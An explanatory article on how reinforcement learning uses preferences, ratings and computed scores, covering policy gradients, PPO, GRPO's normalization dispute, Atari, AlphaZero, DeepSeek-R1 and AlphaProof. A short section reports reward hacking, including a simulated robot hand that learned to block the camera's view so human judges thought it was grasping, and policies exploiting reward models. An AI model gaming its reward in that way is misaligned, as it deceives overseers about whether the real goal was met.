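# Reinforcement learning from an evaluation function: pairwise preferences, human ratings and computed scores

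## Learning by trial and error from a measure of quality

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system improves by trial and error. The system attempts a task, something outside it measures how good the attempt was, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make better attempts more likely. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play chess and Go, controllers for simulated and real robots, and the language models behind chatbots.

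### The loop

The rule by which the system chooses what to do is its policy. Today this is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. A chess program's policy takes in a position and gives out a probability for each legal move. A language model's policy takes in a prompt and gives out probabilities for the next piece of text, over and over, until an answer is complete. Training then runs in a cycle:

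1. The policy produces a batch of attempts, such as games, robot movements or answers.
2. An evaluation function scores them. The term covers whatever assigns a measure of quality to an attempt, be it a person, a trained model or a program.
3. An update changes the network's settings a little, so that behaviour with better scores becomes more probable and behaviour with worse scores less so.
4. The changed policy produces new attempts, and the cycle starts again.

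The number that reaches the training algorithm in the third step is the reward.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a simple example of the loop. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started from a network with random settings and gave it no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. It played against itself, and under the rules each finished game scored +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. After four hours of training, it was outplaying Stockfish, the 2016 champion among chess programs. The training ran on thousands of specialised chips, so those four hours included an enormous number of games.

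### Why the learner needs no model answers

Supervised learning, the more familiar way to train a network, adjusts the network until its outputs resemble the right answers supplied with a set of examples. Because the network learns by copying, it works only as well as the examples do. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a system trained this way may act irrationally where human examples are missing or poor, whereas one trained by trial and error can match or exceed human performance.

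In reinforcement learning, a teacher only has to tell a better attempt from a worse one, which people can often do for tasks they could never demonstrate. For example, people can't show a many-jointed robot with a non-human shape how to move its limbs, but they can watch a video and see whether it fell over. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such judgments to teach a simulated robot a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

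The best-known cases of a learner departing from human practice come from Go. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, learned by playing itself for 40 days. Its lead researcher, David Silver, said in an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that it first rediscovered the corner openings that human players had refined over many centuries. Later in training, it replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

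How much a learner can improve depends on the evaluation function. The rules of Go set no limit, because they identify the winner correctly however strong the players become. A human judge does limit improvement, because the learner gets no credit for changes the judge cannot recognize as better.

Without model answers, a learner has to make many more attempts to find out how to improve, because a grade of 3 out of 7 doesn't show which paragraph was weak or what a 7 would have looked like. If the learner never produces a better attempt, it has nothing to build on. Developers of large language models therefore first train the network to imitate huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to improve particular skills such as mathematics and programming.

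### Return, exploration and value

Many attempts consist of a series of steps, and reward can arrive at any of them. A household robot, in an example from Dharna and colleagues, might earn positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. What the learner tries to increase is the total, which the field calls the return. For rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the usual definition is

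G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. With γ = 1 the return is the plain sum. In chess every move before the last can carry a reward of zero, and the return is then simply the result of the game. This is why a program can learn to sacrifice its queen: the loss of the piece costs no reward if the game ends in a win.

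The learner also has to try things whose worth it does not yet know, which is called exploration. Suppose one opening wins 60% of games and another 40%, and the learner tries each once. The better opening happens to lose and the worse one wins. A learner that always picks the opening with the higher average so far will stay with the worse one indefinitely, because that opening's average will fall toward 0.4 but remain above the better opening's 0. To discover the mistake, it must sometimes play the opening that looks worse, and such exploration loses some reward along the way. AlphaZero's designers added random noise to its move probabilities for this purpose. Language models explore by sampling, so the same prompt yields different answers on different tries.

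An evaluation function is easy to confuse with a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come from a given situation. AlphaZero has both. The rules of the game determine the actual result, z, which is correct by definition. The network learns to forecast that result from the current position, and training reduces the squared difference between z and the forecast, v, which starts out worthless. Computer chess adds to the confusion because chess programmers have long used "evaluation function" for a handcrafted formula that estimates how good a position is from features such as the remaining pieces, pawn structure and king safety. In reinforcement learning terms, that formula serves as a value function.

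### Where the measure comes from, and what it contains

When a teacher reads two school essays that a language model wrote on the same question and picks the better one, that choice is a pairwise preference. When the teacher reads a single essay and marks it from 1 to 7, the mark is a rating. A chess program doesn't need a teacher, because a few lines of code can check the final position and return a computed score for a win, a draw or a loss.

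These sources differ in two ways, and it pays to keep the two apart. One is whether the judge looks at a single attempt or at a pair. Feedback on a single attempt against a fixed scale is absolute, and feedback on one attempt against another is relative. (A won chess game counts as absolute here, even though somebody lost it, because the rules score that one game without reference to any other.)

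Feedback can also be either ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal feedback gives only an order, such as that one output is better than another. Cardinal feedback also gives amounts, so differences can be compared and added up. To tell which kind it is, one can relabel the scale while keeping its order, for example by changing 1, 2, 3 to 1, 2, 50. If this loses nothing the judge meant, the feedback was ordinal.

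| | Order only | Order and amount |
|---|---|---|
| **One attempt** | Ordered grades: "bad", "okay", "good" | Points in a game; number of tests passed |
| **A pair of attempts** | "A is better than B"; "A is much better than B" | "I would pay $5 to have A instead of B" |

Both comparisons and scores can give either an order or an amount. In some methods, for example, people sort single attempts into classes such as "good", "okay" and "bad", which gives only an order. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes several kinds of feedback, including these classes, and notes that graded comparisons have outperformed plain two-way choices as training data.

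A graded comparison such as "A is much better than B" contains more information than "A is better than B", but it still belongs in the left-hand column. "Much better" means a bigger gap than "slightly better", though the gap could be twice as big or fifty times as big.

The lower right cell is the least familiar. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected this kind of feedback by showing annotators two answers to the same prompt and asking how much they would pay to move from the worse to the better. One pair, in which the worse answer was only a spreadsheet error message, received a value of 6.34. Another, in which both answers were accurate but one read more formally, received 0.13. A plain preference would have recorded each pair as one win. Money is useful here because five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar, at least if each dollar matters equally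 to the person paying. However, the annotators didn't actually pay, so the amounts depend on how well people can imagine paying.

Grades from 1 to 7 are not necessarily cardinal, because the step from 2 to 3 may not mean as much to the teacher as the step from 6 to 7. Whitfill and Slocum make the same complaint about five-point scales, on which a 1 is not meaningfully a fifth as good as a 5. Unequal steps matter when grades are averaged. Suppose one policy writes two essays that both earn a 4, and another writes two that earn a 2 and a 7. The second policy has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. But if the teacher actually values a 2 at 0, a 4 at 5 and a 7 at 8, which keeps the grades in the same order, the first policy has the higher average, 5 against 4. Training algorithms routinely average and add rewards, so using raw grades as rewards assumes that the steps are equal. That assumption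 may be roughly right for a given judge and task, but it can't be confirmed from the grades alone.

Computed scores also depend partly on human judgment. Points add up exactly, but somebody chose how many each outcome is worth. Under AlphaZero's scoring, a player who draws every game and a player who wins half and loses half both average 0. Under the football convention of three points for a win and one for a draw, the second player averages 1.5 and the first only 1, so a learner would drift towards riskier play. The algorithm treats the point values as real amounts, whether or not they match what the designer cares about.

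### A model that stands in for the judge

A program can score millions of games, but Christiano and colleagues call direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and each comparison took three to five seconds. At two seconds a clip and four seconds a pair, a person would need a thousand hours to judge a thousand hours of behaviour from a single training run.

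They trained a second network, a reward model, to predict the human judgements. It learns from a modest number of comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links preferences to hidden scores. It then supplies a reward for every attempt, including those no person has seen. People judged less than 1% of the learner's behaviour, and the experiments with real human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A reward model can also learn from ratings of single attempts.

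This saves a great deal of human labour but still requires some. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) still describes the collection of human data as "a critical bottleneck". The reward model also makes mistakes, especially on attempts unlike those it learned from, and the policy keeps producing such attempts as it changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore continued collecting comparisons during training, and found that this prevented the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses.

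Such exploitation is an instance of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve the goal the measure stands for. It can happen wherever the measure and the goal differ, because training optimizes only the measure.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a measure as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true goal. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the measure still omits the kitchen, but it never reverses the owner's ranking. An incomplete measure can therefore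 be harmless, though it is hard to know in advance which omissions are.

A policy can exploit any of these sources of reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats human annotations, labels from AI models and automatic checks as imperfect substitutes for what developers want. Even a person watching the behaviour directly can reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, human judges watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which made the hand look as if it was holding the object. The researchers had to add visual cues so that the judges could estimate depth.

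## How scores change what the learner does

After an evaluation function scores an attempt, the training algorithm uses the score to change the policy. Most algorithms don't use the absolute level of the scores. Many use the gaps between scores and some use only their order, so the choice of algorithm affects how much it matters whether the scores are cardinal.

### The policy gradient

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, and the answers score 2, 5 and 8. The network produces a number for each answer, its logit z, and converts the logits into probabilities:

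pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

With all three logits at 0, each answer has probability 1/3, and the expected score, J = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + p₃R₃, is 5. The algorithm raises J as follows:

1. A small increase in zᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other probability pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ, since the probabilities must add up to 1.
2. Multiplying each rate by the score of the answer it belongs to, and adding up, gives the slope of J with respect to zᵢ. This simplifies to pᵢ(Rᵢ − J).
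3. Each logit moves by its slope times a chosen step size.

The slopes form the policy gradient, the direction in which the expected score rises fastest. The term Rᵢ − J is the advantage, which is how much higher an answer scored than the policy's average on that prompt. Here the advantages are −3, 0 and 3, and the slopes are −1, 0 and 1. With a step size of 0.5, the logits become −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which gives probabilities of about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. The expected score rises from 5 to about 5.96. The middle answer loses a little probability even though its advantage is zero, because the best answer gains more than the worst one loses.

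A language model has far too many possible answers to list, so the algorithm estimates the gradient from samples. The estimate relies on the fact that the slope of a probability p equals p times the slope of log p. The policy already produces each answer with frequency p, so averaging over sampled answers supplies that factor:

gradient of J = average of R × (gradient of log p)

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, where tokens are the short pieces of text that the model writes one at a time. When only the whole answer has a score, every token gets the same multiplier.

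In practice, the algorithm replaces R with R − b, where the baseline b is an estimate of the average score. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the answer. The extra term is b times the sum of the slopes of all the probabilities, and that sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1.

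The baseline reduces noise in the updates. If the algorithm draws the worst answer in the example and uses its raw score of 2, the update raises that answer's logit by 1.33 times the step size. Draws of the better answers outweigh this increase only on average. Subtracting a baseline of 5 changes the multiplier from 2 to −3, so the same draw lowers the logit by twice the step size.

### Which features of a score matter

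Adding 100 to every score also adds 100 to the mean, so the advantages and the update don't change. Without a baseline, the average update still wouldn't change, but drawing the worst answer once would raise its logit by 68 times the step size.

Multiplying every score by 10 makes the update ten times as long without changing its direction. In the example, the logits move to −5, 0 and 5, and the best answer's probability rises to 0.993 in one step. This is fine if the scores are right, but the learner almost stops exploring after a single update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, warns that very large advantages make updates too aggressive and that tiny ones make them vanish. Dividing the step size by 10 cancels the multiplication exactly. Adam, a widely used optimizer, cancels much of it automatically because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient.

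Changing the gaps between scores can change the direction of the update, even when the order stays the same. With scores of 2, 3 and 8, the mean is 4.33 and the middle answer's advantage is −1.33, so the same step cuts its probability from 0.33 to 0.24. With scores of 2, 7 and 8, its advantage is +1.33 and its probability rises to 0.38. A teacher who grades essays from 1 to 7 may choose arbitrarily between a 3 and a 4 for a mediocre essay, but that choice can determine whether the policy writes more such essays or fewer.

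### Limits on how far the policy moves

Producing attempts takes a lot of time or computation, so developers like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) that repeated steps on the same data often cause "destructively large policy updates".

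Their remedy, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. If the advantage is positive, the training objective stops rewarding increases once the ratio passes 1 + ε. If the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding decreases once the ratio drops below 1 − ε. A common value for ε is 0.2. In the three-answer example, this clipping would remove any incentive to push the best answer above 0.40 or the worst below 0.27 until the policy produces new attempts. The policy can still end up outside those limits, since one large step can overshoot them. If a bad answer has become more likely, clipping doesn't apply, and the full gradient pushes its probability back down.

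Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training without any limit averaged −0.39 because it ended far below the random policy on one task. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version that instead penalized the distance between the new and old policies averaged 0.74.

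A limit on the ratio is tighter for rare actions than for common ones. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of two tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9. With ε = 0.2, the first can rise only to 0.012, while the second has no effective limit because its ceiling, 1.08, is above 1. The system raises the upper ε to 0.28 to leave more room for exploration. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage for its R1 reasoning model, so a token could become eleven times as likely before clipping took effect. The company found that lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values risked instability.

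Clipping restrains each round of updates, but many small rounds can still carry the policy a long way. A second device, the drift penalty, measures the total distance from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes

J − β × KL, where KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / pᵢ,ref)

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how large the penalty is for a given KL. The single step in the example has a KL of about 0.08.

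With this penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to pᵢ,ref × exp(Rᵢ/β), instead of putting all the probability on the top answer. For β = 3, the answers scoring 2, 5 and 8 get probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Adding 100 to every score still changes nothing, because the common factor cancels. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt also changes nothing. But multiplying the scores by 10 now has a permanent effect, which a smaller step size can't undo. It is equivalent to making the penalty ten times weaker, and it raises the best answer's final probability above 0.9999.

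The penalty mainly protects against errors in a reward model. Liu and colleagues explain that it keeps the policy close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. They dropped the penalty, arguing that this reason does not apply when a program checks the answers. DAPO's developers also dropped it, because they considered it unnecessary for a model whose behaviour has to change a great deal as it learns to reason at length. DeepSeek kept a small penalty, with β at 0.001, but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying the model to its starting point.

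### Comparing attempts at the same prompt

PPO usually gets its baseline from a value function, which is costly to train alongside a large language model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, does without it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores in the group spread around their mean. DeepSeek drew 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step.

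Subtracting the group mean is uncontroversial. The mean includes the score of the answer being evaluated, so it isn't quite independent of that answer, but Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this only shrinks the update by a constant factor.

The division has a larger effect. The scores 2, 5 and 8 have a standard deviation of 2.45, which gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. For 20, 50 and 80 the standard deviation is 24.5, and the advantages are again −1.22, 0 and 1.22. An evaluation function may have awarded both sets on one absolute scale, perhaps because the second prompt concerns a drug dose and the first the wording of a greeting. GRPO gives them equal weight, so the scores no longer convey that one choice matters ten times as much as the other. (Whether people's judgements can supply such information in the first place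 is a separate problem.)

Normalizing scores within a group preserves their relative spacing, so 2, 3 and 8 become −0.89, −0.51 and 1.40. In a group of two, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their scores differed by 0.01 or 50, so two absolute scores have exactly the same effect as one pairwise preference.

### The dispute over the division

In March 2025, Liu and colleagues criticized dividing by the standard deviation for creating a "difficulty bias". When nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives that question extra weight. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also removes a separate division by answer length, which had weakened the penalty on long wrong answers. Their experiments made both changes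 at once, and the main benefit they report, shorter wrong answers, fits the length change better than the standard deviation change.

Bay and Yearick calculate the size of the difficulty bias when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If k of G answers are right, the standard deviation of the scores is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. They prove that a GRPO update equals σ times the contrast between the right and wrong answers, which is the average gradient of log p for the right ones minus that for the wrong ones. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the multiplier is σ². In a group of eight, σ is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for a 7–1 split. If the contrast is equally strong in both, the 7–1 group moves the policy 66% as far as the even one with the division, and 44% as far without it.

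When one of eight answers scores differently from the rest, its advantage has a size of 2.65, while the other seven have advantages of only 0.38 each. In an evenly split group, each answer's advantage has a size of 1, and the group as a whole counts for more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the formula as responding most strongly to prompts whose answers nearly all get the same score, which is true of the one odd answer but not of the whole group.

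Even so, the division changes what the training maximizes. In large groups, the learner raises the average of 2 arcsin(√p), where p is the success rate on a prompt, instead of the average success rate. A gain of one percentage point at a success rate of 5% then counts about 2.3 times as much as the same gain at 50%. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, the division raises the share of weight on the easiest and hardest problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

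Extra weight on hard problems may be desirable. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, where Dr. GRPO stalled. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) also interprets the division favourably, as evening out how much the policy can learn from each question under a drift penalty. Developers have reason to object to the division if they want the highest average accuracy, but may prefer to keep it if they mainly want progress on hard problems.

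The objection is stronger when scores have many levels. A group of answers scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 gets the same advantages as one scoring 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the answers in the second group barely differ. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, scored writing and advice on a scale from 0 to 1 and trained without the division. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), the learner forecast real events under a scoring rule that penalized rare, confident mistakes very heavily. Dividing separately for each question shrank those penalties and so weakened the signal that teaches a forecaster not to be overconfident.

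Small gaps may also be entirely noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on language models that make recommendations, considers a group of eight answers in which seven tie and one scores slightly higher. However small the difference, the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same as if it were the only correct one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version above.) If the difference reflects only which people happened to respond, the policy gets a full-sized update in a random direction.

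Despite these arguments, several direct tests found little difference:

- *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by that of a larger batch of prompts, and not dividing. Neither performance nor answer length differed significantly.
- Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the same comparison on maths problems, as part of a study that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. All three options performed similarly.
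- *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a small model on school arithmetic problems for 80 steps. The gaps between versions were about as large as those between repeated runs of the same version.

Right-or-wrong scoring probably explains much of this. With 16 answers per prompt, as in the main experiments by Khatri and colleagues, σ lies between 0.24 and 0.5 for every group that contains both right and wrong answers. Dividing by σ can therefore change the relative weight of two such prompts by a factor of about two at most. With finely graded scores, σ can be arbitrarily close to zero, so these tests are weak evidence about what happens with essays, forecasts or human ratings.

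Removing the division can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Averaged over five runs, ordinary GRPO reached 76% correct format and GRPO without the division reached 0%, though the two were almost equally accurate on the calls themselves. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them worked best, at 81%. When a training run adds several rewards together, their relative scales matter, and removing the division doesn't set them correctly.

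A common compromise is to subtract each group's own mean and then divide by one standard deviation for the whole batch. If a batch contains the 2, 5, 8 group and the 20, 50, 80 group, the lowest and highest scores get advantages of ±0.17 in the first group and ±1.72 in the second. This preserves the tenfold difference between the prompts while still limiting the overall step size. Magistral's developers and Khatri and colleagues both chose to divide by the batch standard deviation. *Part I* (2025), a study of training techniques for reasoning, found this clearly better than dividing by each group's standard deviation, but attributes the gain to smaller updates, which a lower step size might also have provided. The developers of the Olmo 3 language models dropped the division because of the difficulty bias, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

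### Why a group of equal scores teaches nothing

If three answers all score 5, each has an advantage of zero, and the update is zero. The same happens if all three score 8. The evaluation function may have found the answers excellent or dreadful, but the algorithm has no better answer to favour over a worse one. (PPO's learned baseline works differently here: if it had predicted 5 and every answer scored 8, each would get an advantage of +3.)

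When answers are scored only as right or wrong, all the answers in a group often get the same score. For a prompt with success rate p, the probability of this in a group of G answers is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. In groups of eight, that is under 1% for a prompt the policy solves half the time and 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick put it at 44% across Big-Math. Larger groups help, but Bay and Yearick calculate that obtaining 95% of the ideal update takes 11 answers on a prompt solved half the time and 69 on one solved 5% of the time.

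A drift penalty still affects the updates when all the answers in a group get the same score. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 maths problems that it had always or never solved in 512 attempts. The reward signal vanished and the penalty dominated the updates, so training mainly kept the model close to the reference model.

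DAPO solves this by discarding unanimous groups and sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. When its developers added this to their other changes, accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single change. They added the changes one after another, so the gain might have been different in another order. Olmo 3's developers also filter out unanimous groups.

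Filtering also introduces a bias, which *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses. If a prompt's true success rate is 5%, any group of eight answers that passes the filter contains at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 12.5%. This higher mean understates the advantage of a right answer. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it.

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines another option, adding artificial wrong answers to an all-correct group. Adding one to a group of eight gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight gives 0.97. But larger advantages did not improve performance, perhaps because adding more artificial wrong answers gives no information about which correct answer is best.

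### Best-of-n selection

A simpler way to use scores is to sample n answers from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. A developer can do this whenever a user asks a question, without changing the policy, or can train the policy to imitate the answers it kept.

Three draws from the example's original policy include the best answer with probability 19/27, or about 0.70. The selected answer scores 7 on average, compared with 5 for a single draw. If the scores were 2, 3 and 8, or 1, 2 and 50, the same answers would win with the same probabilities, because only the order counts. Best-of-n can therefore use rankings without assuming anything about the size of the gaps between answers. However, it treats a narrow win the same as a decisive one, and a policy that imitates the winners will imitate the best answer in a group even when all the answers are bad.

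The table shows how each method responds to changes in the scores, ignoring the drift penalty and any rescaling by the optimizer. The batch standard deviation here is calculated after subtracting each prompt's mean score from its scores.

| Change to the scores | Subtract the prompt's mean | Also divide by the batch's standard deviation | Also divide by the group's standard deviation (GRPO) | Best-of-n |
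|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 to every score | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Add 100 to one prompt's scores | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply every score by 10 | Steps ten times as large | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply one prompt's scores by 10 | That prompt counts ten times as much | That prompt counts ten times as much relative to the others | No effect | No effect |
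| Change the gaps but keep the order | Changes the update | Changes the update | Changes the update, except in groups of two | No effect |

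## Scores computed by a program

When a program computes the score, computing power rather than human time limits how much a learner can practise. The table lists the main kinds of scoring program.

| Task | What the program examines | What it returns | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari game | The game's own score counter | The change in points | During play, whenever the score changes |
| Chess or Go | The final position | +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw | Once, at the end |
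| Programming | The code's output on prepared inputs, called unit tests | 1 if every output is right and 0 otherwise, or the share of tests passed | Once, after the code is complete |
| Maths with a definite answer | The final answer, next to a reference answer | 1 for a match, 0 otherwise | Once, after the answer is complete |
| Formal proof | Every step of a proof in a language such as Lean | Whether each step is valid and whether the proof is complete | After each step |

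*What Broke & Why* recommends computing scores with a program wherever the task allows it, because a program returns the same score every time, instantly and at almost no cost. The guide concedes that most open-ended help can't be scored this way.

The programs in the table differ in how much of an attempt they check. Answer matching checks only the final result. Unit tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, checks every logical step.

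### Points in Atari games

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network to play seven games from screen images. The reward at each step was the change in the game score. The network had no other information about the rules or aim of any game.

Their method, Q-learning, works differently from a policy gradient. The network predicts the return that each joystick action will lead to, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. After each step, training moves the prediction for the chosen action towards

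r + γ × (the highest prediction for the next screen)

where r is the reward just received. If an action leads to a screen with good prospects, its own prediction rises, even if the points come much later. Over many updates, the value of a distant reward spreads back to the actions that made it possible. With the same network design and settings for every game, the agent beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three.

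The highest possible scores in Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Prediction errors grow with the rewards, so a step size that suits one game can be far too large or too small for another. Mnih and colleagues therefore replaced every positive reward with +1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, and left zero rewards unchanged.

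Their better-known 2015 agent, which reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of 49 games, clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1. Since Atari scores are whole numbers, this also turns every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that the agent therefore treats rewards of 1 and 1,000 the same.

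Clipping keeps only the sign of each reward, so the learner maximizes the number of times it scores instead of the number of points. If it can hit either one target worth 1,000 points or two worth 10 points each, it will prefer the two. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) tested an alternative that keeps the true rewards and automatically rescales the network's predictions. In one game, the agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and ignored the mothership. The alternative did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games and worse on the rest. The median difference was +0.4% and the mean was +34%, which suggests that counting scoring events is a good substitute for points in most games and a poor one in a few.

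### Winning and losing

AlphaZero received one score per game, after perhaps a hundred moves, and that score didn't show which move decided the result. Silver and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, AlphaZero learned a value function, which predicted the result from each position. A single game is weak evidence about any one move, but over millions of games the positions that follow a typical blunder lead to losses more often, so the predictions for those positions fall. Second, the program searched ahead before each move, using these predictions to judge the positions it reached. The search usually found better moves than its neural network alone would have chosen, and training made the network's move probabilities more like the search's.

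Playing against itself also gave AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength at every stage of training. If it had started by playing Stockfish, it would have lost every game and learned almost nothing, because every score would have been −1.

In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In chess, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

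### Checkable answers for language models

Language models can learn from computed scores when their answers are checkable. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In the best-known case, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, took a model that had not yet had any training in following instructions and gave it problems in maths, programming and logic. The reward for each answer was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

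- The accuracy reward depended on the final result. For maths, the model had to put its answer in a set place, such as a box, where a rule could compare it with the correct one. For competition programming, the developers ran the code on a set of test cases.
- The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two markers.

The two-part reward used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not judge its reasoning. During 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 math exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several tries raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew much longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches.

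Qualities that the reward did not measure did not improve in the same way. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's chat answers with those of a reference model. The finished DeepSeek-R1, which also learned from example answers and from a reward model trained on preferences, scored 87.6%, but it was hardly better than R1-Zero at AIME (79.8%).

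DeepSeek added another computed score, the share of words in the intended language, to reduce language mixing. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. The company did not use trained reward models for reasoning problems because it had found that policies exploit them in long training runs. It had no computed score for general helpfulness, so it used a reward model for that, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

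### Proofs that a computer can check

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learns from a much stricter checker, Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats proving theorems in Lean as a kind of game. The policy receives what remains to be proved and picks a tactic, a command that advances the proof by a step. Lean carries out the tactic or rejects it. The game ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so the shortest proof gets the highest return.

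When a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proofs, AlphaProof counts only the steps in the longest branch. If one tactic creates two parts that take three and five further steps, the return is −6, whereas adding up all the steps would give −9. This encourages the policy to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

AlphaProof needed far more training problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about a million maths problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations could be wrong without spoiling the training, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove a formal statement even if it doesn't match the original problem.

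Experts translated the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by hand, and AlphaProof proved three of them, including the hardest problem of the competition. Each proof took two to three days of extra training on variants of the problem. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

### Computed scores at a larger scale

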